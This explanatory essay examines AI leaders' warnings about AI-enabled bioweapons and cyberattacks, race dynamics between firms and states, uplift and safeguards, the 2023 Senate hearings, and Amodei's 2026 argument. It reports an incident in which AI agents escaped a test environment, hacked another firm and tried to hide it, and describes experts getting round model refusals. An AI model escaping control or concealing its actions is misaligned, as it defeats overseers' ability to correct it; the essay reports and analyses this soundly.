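# Warnings from AI leaders about biological and other catastrophic misuse, and the role of race dynamics in them

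## What the warnings are about and how competition enters

Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies and some of the scientists whose research those companies build on have publicly warned that AI could help people cause mass deaths. They most often mention biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Most of them are also competing with one another to build the technology, so listeners have had to ask whether the danger is real and why people who believe in it continue their work.

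Several AI leaders issued warnings in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the maker of Claude), called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within days, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), acknowledged that AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk, head of xAI, pointed to his 2014 post saying that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). The warnings concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

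Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. Company leaders use a lower threshold. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes of biological weapons that could threaten millions.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that over about nine months it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted Claude's help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a dangerous virus in the laboratory to study it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded that intent is hard to judge, because the same work can serve medicine.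 The company presented the cases as evidence that significant research of this kind has links to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", not as a sign of imminent attack.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. OpenAI disclosed a partial example in August 2026, when it said that its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, then hacked into another AI firm, Hugging Face, to complete the test, and tried to hide what they had done. No person had wanted the attack, though ABC News reports that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the full scenario as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear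 path to regaining it, and the episode falls well short of that. The most discussed route to that outcome is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building its more capable successors and people can no longer follow the process. Analysts disagree sharply about how likely this is.

These two dangers call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, whereas loss of control depends on careful training, how well developers can see inside a model, and their willingness to hold it back. Checks on customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved no malicious customer, and a perfectly obedient model would still help a terrorist. Evidence for one danger is therefore weak support for a remedy aimed at the other, and speakers who conflate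 the two can make a proposal look better supported than it is. The dangers overlap in some cases, such as when someone instructs an AI system to escape human control.

### Why biology stands apart

Unlike a bomb or a poison, which harms the people near it, a contagious agent spreads through the people it infects, so the damage is not limited by the attacker's resources or to the place of the attack. The 1918 influenza, which was not engineered, killed between 50 and 100 million people, according to the figures Grey and Segerie use.

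Defence is also slow. Doctors have to notice the outbreak and identify the cause before anyone can develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment or vaccine. Amodei says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American and European regulators. Emergency procedures can shorten this a great deal, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines, but the virus had spread around the world before the first vaccine was ready. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes release a fix within days. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers already have an advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and that AI may widen it.

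Security specialists largely share the worry. In a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Respondents ranked pathogens that could start a pandemic above chemical attack, and their main concern was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. Amodei similarly fears that AI could give the ability to people who so far have had only the motive. The survey measures opinion, though, and other experts think the remaining barriers are high because a novice still needs equipment and controlled materials and must carry out difficult procedures by hand.

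### Uplift, safeguards and open-weight models

Much of that disagreement is about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. If 10 novices in 100 can finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 can when they also have an AI model, the uplift is five in 100. The comparison matters because a model may provide alarming facts and still add nothing to what a search would have found. Researchers can seldom measure uplift on real weapons, because weapons treaties and national security law restrict such tests and publishing the results could help an attacker. Instead, they often test people on harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, and then have to judge how far the results apply to a real weapon.

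Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use them and check who the customers are. Many also run a classifier, a second AI system that blocks inputs and outputs that look dangerous. Developers combine these measures because each sometimes fails. A company's safety framework is its published rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models gave such help.

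Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. One response is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company.

None of these measures works well on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Once they are public, the maker cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody sees what users ask. Open weights also have benefits, especially for researchers and poorer countries that could never afford to train such a model. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and that the gap had narrowed. If so, an unguarded model may be able to do the same things as a safeguarded closed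 model only months later. Specialised biological tools are even less protected. Of the 375 tools in one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% had any safeguards.

### Why two careful rivals may both hurry

Race dynamics are pressures on rival firms or states to move faster or spend less on safety because others might get ahead. They can take the form of what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two firms might each have a stronger model almost ready and be able to test it for another six months. If the rival waits, a firm can take customers by releasing early, and if the rival releases early, a firm that waits loses customers while a poorly tested model reaches the market anyway. Releasing early looks better in either case, so both firms do it, even though both would prefer that both waited.

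Whether competition traps AI companies depends on the risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both cut corners do better than two careful ones if there is no such risk. Only the risk that builds up over the race can leave both worse off for rushing. A chief executive who thinks the risk is small may therefore see only ordinary competition, while one who thinks it is large may have a selfish reason to slow down, because a disaster could ruin both firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out formally when this shared fear is enough to produce restraint.

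That selfish reason is weaker for misuse, because the victims of an attack are mostly strangers to the company whose model assisted it. Bengio and colleagues note that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on others or that nobody can trace back to them. An attacker can also pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so every company can excuse itself by saying that its own product adds little to what a rival's already makes possible. That may be true of each product, but it is misleading because small additions to the risk accumulate.

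Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, firms copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers and improve their reputations. In a race to the bottom, they drop precautions to gain an advantage. Unilateral restraint, by contrast, means that one firm or state slows down or adds safeguards whether or not others do. In 2026 Amodei proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

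Competition between states is harder to restrain than competition between firms. The US government could require the same tests of two American companies, so that neither would be penalised for being careful, but no authority can do this for the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that governments value being ahead of an opponent more than being safe in absolute terms, and on that assumption a country that pauses alone falls behind. The two races also reinforce each other, because a firm can oppose a national rule by arguing that it would hand the lead to a foreign power. Amodei himself sees some force in that argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called AI a "glittering prize" on which civilisation finds it very hard to impose restraint. He also wrote, in a passage that Futurism's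 *In Excelsis AI* quotes, that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

### The speakers and their companies

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with six others in 2021. Altman leads OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. Musk helped found OpenAI, left it, and now runs SpaceX, which includes xAI. Prominent academics who have given warnings include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since spoken freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and Hinton is one of its senior advisers, so the report is not wholly separate from the people who gave the warnings.

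Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because in October 2026 it filed the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company earned that $16.3 billion in the first half of the year by selling access to its Claude models, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. Of its $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares; the operating loss was $693 million. According to press reports, Anthropic sought a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

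Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Anthropic owes the same three companies at least $269 billion for computing and has no advertising business to fall back on, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. If it paused sales for long, it would still owe that money. OpenAI also depends on selling AI, through ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to its models. Google can draw on revenue from advertising, while SpaceX, which investors valued at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026, can draw on revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet.

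### Three questions to put to a warning

The evidence behind a warning may be a controlled trial, a real incident, a company's private test of its own model, or a forecast. A forecast can be reasonable before any harm has occurred, but a claim about what models can do today has to meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma that such forecasts create for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

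AI leaders may benefit from their own warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slower race could preserve a leader's position, and describing its technology as dangerously powerful can help advertise it. Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of both hype and capture. But strict enforcement of its usage policies seems to cost the company substantial revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking those policies, which would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on the first half's sales alone. The policies cover far more than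 weapons.

An AI leader may treat a competitor's speed as a reason to hurry, to promise caution only if others do the same, or to ask for a law that binds everyone. A company that holds back a product while its rivals sell theirs gives up sales, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Continuing to build is weaker evidence of insincerity, since a person who sincerely fears the technology may keep building it in the belief that a less careful rival would otherwise set the pace of development.

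## The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Over the next four months, AI scientists and company heads issued a series of public warnings. These barely mentioned biological weapons until July, when Amodei made them the focus of his testimony to the US Senate.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the first of these warnings in March. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue under the proposal.

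Their argument was largely about competition. They wrote that labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. They mentioned dangerous biology only in a footnote, which listed gain-of-function research among the technologies society had already paused.

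More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, who joined on 29 March according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk signed too. A Verge report, quoted by the blog Joe.My.God., also named the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies best placed to train a more powerful model than GPT-4, did not sign. Musk had a commercial interest in a pause because he launched xAI the same year, and a pause by the leading companies would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

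### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape.

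Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to say which abilities should trigger the licensing rules. Altman offered two off the cuff: manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to "create novel biological agents". He gave no evidence about what GPT-4 could do in biology. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), mentions unconventional weapons only in a list of subjects that outside experts had probed before the model's release.

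Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would support the six-month pause. Altman said that the letter had the wrong frame, and that when a company stops should depend on audits and safety standards, not a fixed period. He was not sure what everyone would do after a six-month pause, except perhaps pause for another six. He added that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. OpenAI therefore expected to do much of what the signatories wanted, but Altman would not accept it as an obligation, and outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI did it.

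Others at the hearing also doubted that a pause could work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back mass releases until developers had shown their systems were safe. Christina Montgomery of IBM questioned whether a pause was practical. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race," and the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, warned that foreign adversaries would not wait.

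The senators also asked about Altman's motives. He said he owned no shares in OpenAI, which had taken a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft in January. Marcus warned that regulatory capture could shut out small firms. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects could work under lighter rules, below a threshold set by computing power or, preferably, by what a model can do.

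That is a fair answer to the worry about small firms, at least until one grows into a serious rival and crosses the threshold. It does not answer Hawley's objection, because an agency that licenses only a handful of very large companies may be especially easy for them to influence. Altman's enthusiasm for regulation also cooled. Fortune (2025) reports that by May 2025 he was telling senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

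### One sentence on extinction

Two weeks after Altman's appearance, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the centre explains that it kept the text short so that people could voice concern about the most severe risks and see how many others shared it.

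Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. Other signatories included Bill Gates, Mostaque, two co-founders of xAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

The signatures made it hard to dismiss the worry as fringe, but they are weak evidence about any particular danger. The sentence contains no probability, no explanation of how extinction would happen and no remedy. Pandemics appear only as a comparison, so a person could sign without believing that AI would help anyone cause one. Signing also didn't commit any company to anything, which may be why executives who hadn't signed the pause letter signed this statement.

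Some people feared that talk of extinction would distract from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered in the press release that governments should deal with both. He said that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

### Amodei's biological forecast

Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he grouped the risks by how soon they might occur. He said bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy were already present, while AI systems that might threaten humanity as a whole were further off and hard to make policy for. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks two to three years ahead, when AI might be good enough at science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction,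 above all in biology.

Some steps in making a biological weapon, he wrote, require specialised knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could supply part of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that, without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", they would "fill in all the missing pieces". Many more people might then have the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

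In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, Amodei's spoken summary repeats the forecast almost word for word but leaves out the condition about guardrails. A Washington Post article, which the security firm Red Sky Alliance reprinted as *AI to Create BioWeapons ?*, shortened the forecast further, to a prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. That is a much weaker claim than the original one about all the missing pieces.

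Amodei based the forecast on a six-month study by his own company, Anthropic, which published an outline the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming is a kind of adversarial testing. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a version of Anthropic's model without the monitoring on its public product, and learning to get round the model's refusals. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, rarely in most of the areas they studied but often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that an AI model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

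The study showed what experts could get out of a model, not what a beginner could do with it. An expert knows which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic still wanted to run an experiment comparing AI with a search engine, so it had not yet measured uplift. It also kept the detailed results secret, for understandable reasons, so other scientists could not check them. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results "disquieting".

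The most common objection was that dangerous biological information was already on the internet. Amodei replied that the study had looked specifically at steps that are not available there. Anthropic added that an attacker has to string together many correct pieces of information, so finding a few online is not enough. Both points are reasonable, but without a published comparison the public could not check how much AI contributed.

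The extrapolation also had a weakness, because rapid growth in the power of AI systems made large improvements likely but could not show how many of the missing steps in weapons work a model would master, or when. Amodei proposed to measure a system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, while speed doubled every one to two years and efficiency doubled about every year. Together, these rates come to between 6-fold and 20-fold a year, or about 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years.

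### What Amodei asked for, and why he kept building

He asked Congress for three things. The first was a secure AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers, which would mean strict cybersecurity standards for companies such as his. The second was compulsory safety testing, during training and before release, that gave priority to biological and other national security risks. The third was money for the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the work.

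Amodei acknowledged that rigorous tests might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". His company stood to lose from a slowdown, though perhaps less than rivals that had not yet begun such testing. Google had invested about $300 million in it at the time, according to the Post article.

He also explained why he was building a technology that worried him so much. Besides pointing to its benefits, he argued that researchers often need powerful AI to develop protections against powerful AI, and that if the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would get it instead. He therefore asked for control of the supply chain, which he wrote would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

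### How to tell whether the forecast came true

The forecast period, two to three years after the testimony, runs from July 2025 to July 2026. The forecast was for models without guardrails, so a proper test would use a leading model from that period with its safeguards removed, or an open-weight model of similar ability. The absence of an attack would prove little, since safeguards might have worked and few people want to commit mass murder. A high score on a written biology exam would not be enough to confirm the forecast, because the claim covered every missing step.

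"All the missing pieces" has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow one, an unguarded model would have to give correct, usable information for each step that a search engine cannot supply, which specialists could check without anyone entering a laboratory. On the broad one, people without specialist training would have to complete realistic stand-ins for the whole process with the model's help, while a similar group with only the internet failed. The broad reading fits Amodei's remark about who would have the "technical capability" for an attack. If unguarded models in July 2026 still left gaps or made errors that would ruin the attempt, the forecast was wrong on both readings, or at least premature. The forecast is somewhat harder to refute because it claimed only a "substantial risk", and a risk can be real even if the event never happens.

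Anthropic found in a small early trial that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, released in February 2025, helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### What the companies did next

Four days before Amodei testified, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their systems for biological and cyber risks. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

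Anthropic changed how it trained its model so that the model would better distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and added classifiers to its public product. It also began a trial scheme for telling other labs about dangers it found. *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes Anthropic giving away test data that other developers could use. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

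The companies took more precautions than they had a year earlier, but they kept building new models without slowing their competition. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in the same month that Amodei warned the Senate that bad actors could repurpose open models if those became powerful enough. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model a week before that warning. Google announced Gemini in December 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, each presenting its largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May.

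### Was the pause a mistake?

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei himself called for slower development in September 2026, with support from Altman and Musk. Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 models had become capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

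The signatories of 2023 said the labs should use the six months to agree on common safety protocols that outside experts would audit, while governments set up regulators, tracked large computing facilities and settled who was liable for harm. Little of that requires a model capable of deception. Amodei's reason applies to loss of control. It is much less convincing for misuse, because he said in 2023 that the danger was two to three years away and that the tests for it were still primitive. Researchers might have used the six months to improve those tests.

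A six-month pause might also have been wasted. A year after the hearings, Congress had neither created the licensing agency Altman proposed nor required the tests Amodei proposed, and there is little reason to think a pause would have made it act much faster.

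## Dario Amodei's argument that AI could put biological weapons within ordinary reach

In January 2026, about halfway through the period he had named to the Senate, Amodei returned to biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In one section of the essay, he considers who commits mass murder and why so few people do. He begins by supposing that developers have solved the problem of losing control of AI, so AI systems do what people ask. In this scenario, anyone can rent a system that outperforms a Nobel laureate in most fields, and some of the customers will want to kill people.

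Amodei starts from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy published 25 years earlier. Mass killing needs both motive and ability, and Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups a destructive power that had previously required rare materials or large facilities. Amodei thinks AI could do this for biology, the field that worries him most.

### The steps of the argument

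Amodei claims that people rarely have both the motive and the ability to kill many people, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but probably can't do anything worse than a school shooting. Amodei supports this empirical claim with a character sketch and some famous exceptions, but no data.

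Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He answers in a footnote that this is to be expected if attacks are hard to carry out. Only able people succeed, so the attackers we know about are able, regardless of how able most would-be attackers are. The logic is sound, but it also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm his claim, because the record would look much the same if motive and ability were unrelated.

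Amodei then argues that AI would give the ability to people who have only the motive. He imagines a model coaching an average person through a long process over weeks or months and working out what went wrong, much as technical support does for someone with a broken computer. He wrote that models were approaching the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish, or "may already have reached" it. His argument also requires that models can help an unskilled person turn that knowledge into work done by hand, which has to be tested by experiment.

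Finally, Amodei adds up the risk over millions of people and a few years, and finds "a serious risk of a major attack", possibly with millions of casualties. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes possible. His argument assumes that enough people want to carry one out, but he expresses this as a worry rather than an estimate, writing that he is "worried there are potentially a large number" of them.

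### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Let N be the number of people who would attack if they could, and p the chance that any one of them carries out a successful attack in a given year. If people act independently and N and p stay constant, the chance that none of them succeeds in t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

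The figures below are made up to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates.

| People who would act (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% |

When p is small, only the product of N and p matters, so having ten times as many people has the same effect as a tenfold rise in each person's chance. If N and p could each be ten times higher or lower than in the second row, the overall chance could be anything from 0.1% to near certainty. It also grows over time. Amodei writes that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That is true for any p above zero, but on the figures in the top row the chance would take nearly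 700 years to reach one half.

Nobody knows either number. There is no way to count the people who would attack if they were able to, because they have not yet done anything. Mass shooters are a possible guide, but wanting to shoot one's classmates is different from wanting to start an epidemic. As for p, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge stops people.

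AI would mainly affect p. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling p would raise the top row from 1% to 3%. His argument requires a much larger increase, one that gives a real chance of success to people who had practically none.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many people had the means to end it. He counted people with the ability, whatever their motive, and included about 180,000 authors who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Even with optimistic assumptions about their psychology, he got a median survival time of decades to centuries. The estimate is so low partly because he assumed that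 all of these people could use a future technique that never failed.

People also differ in how dangerous they are. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accounts for this by counting a person with twice the usual chance as two people. By the same rule, a disgruntled virologist who is 1,000 times likelier to succeed than a novice counts as 1,000 novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers, but the specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey worried mainly about less skilled ones. Amodei discusses skilled individuals in only one sentence, where he says AI might let them do even more damage.

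The assumption of independence is harder to fix. In the third row, 10,000 people with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each make an attack 63% likely. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that some obstacle AI cannot remove stops all of them, and a 10% chance that no such obstacle exists and each person's yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. The average p is the same, but the chance of an attack falls to 10%. Adding would-be attackers makes little difference if the same obstacle stops them all.

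### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of motive. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. The nonproliferation scholar Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, its chief biological expert, had studied virology at doctoral level. (Amodei's footnote mistakenly calls Endo the leader of the cult.)

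In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and other targets. It had tested the liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects, but sprayed it anyway. Three years later it tried anthrax. Apparently nobody fell ill from either, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. But in 1995 the cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

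This supports Amodei on an important point, since the cult members had motive, money and some training but still lacked the ability. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research with them. He said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Amodei thinks a patient AI tutor might replace that practical feel.

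But Bleek argues that the cult failed for so many reasons that solving one problem would probably have left it facing another. Some of the trouble was carelessness. A model could have warned the members that their liquid was useless, but they could already have learned that from the mice.

Aum also fits poorly with the claim about correlation. Asahara had practised acupuncture and Chinese medicine, and he found followers with the scientific training he lacked. A group can combine one person's motive with another's ability, with or without AI. The cult also kept trying for years despite repeated failures, so a lack of patience did not stop it. According to Bleek, Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

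The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. An outside review, described in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, and took no position on Ivins's guilt. Amodei says only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks.

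If the Department of Justice is right, Ivins was one of very few researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. But he does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Investigators believed he was afraid of losing the vaccine programme he had spent his career on, and the attacks revived it. In two of the letters, the sender told the reader to take penicillin, and in two others the sender disclosed the anthrax.

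Amodei writes that the historical attackers he cites did not use contagious agents because they could not make or obtain them. That is plausible for Aum, but Ivins's motive explains his choice just as well. He wanted support for an anthrax vaccine, and an epidemic of another disease would not have helped. Ivins also does not fit the picture of the stable scientist. Investigators described serious mental health problems and a history of homicidal threats going back to his student days, yet he had worked on anthrax for more than 20 years.

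Both cases fit the claim that people seldom have both the motive and the ability for mass killing, since Aum lacked the ability and Ivins lacked the motive. But they are only two cases, and Amodei chose them because they were famous.

### The objections he answers

Amodei returns to an objection he faced in 2023, that the dangerous information was already public. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "much, if not all" of it was available to anyone good at searching the internet. Amodei had replied that some key steps are not online. He now adds that much of the practical know-how is also missing, and that by the end of 2023 models were providing more than Google could for some of the steps. His evidence again comes from company tests that the public cannot check.

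His reply also raises the question of how models, which learn largely from text, could have practical know-how that is supposedly unwritten. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, suggested to Transformer that what experts call tacit knowledge may be many scattered facts that people can connect only through years of experience. A model can hold them all at once. If he is right, models may already have some of the knowledge Aum lacked, though somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

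Amodei says the sceptics then "retreated" to saying that models could not help from start to finish. This may not have been a retreat, since a model can offer more than a search engine and still leave an attacker well short of a weapon. In response, he cites the doubling or tripling mentioned above and Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. But Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision", so it is poor evidence that the model could guide anyone through the whole process.

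His boldest claim here is that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology produce a bioweapon. Even if that is correct, such a graduate has shown some of the "discipline or skill" that the disturbed loner in his main argument lacks. The claim would therefore support a danger from a smaller and more capable group.

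Others object that society can block bioweapons in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Amodei agrees that companies that make DNA to order should have to screen their orders, which no federal rule then required, but he thinks screening should add to safeguards on models, not replace them. That is reasonable, but it deals with only one barrier, and he gives no separate reply in the essay about laboratory equipment, secrecy or the difficulty of spreading an agent, which was one of Aum's problems. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies such risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. His view suggests that additional money may be better spent on things other than work on AI models, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

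Amodei thinks the best objection is that few attackers would choose biology. Germs may infect the person who releases them, are hard to aim, and do not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The months of careful work required would also try the patience of most disturbed individuals. He adds that methods of murder seem to come and go like fads, with serial killers copying one another in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters doing so later.

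Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". He argues that motives can change for no reason, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are willing to prepare for a long time, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". The last point overlooks that people with the motive can still fail, as Aum did repeatedly in its biological attacks. The point about fads partly supports him, because a successful first biological attack could inspire imitators and so make a second more likely, although imitators would not make the first more likely.

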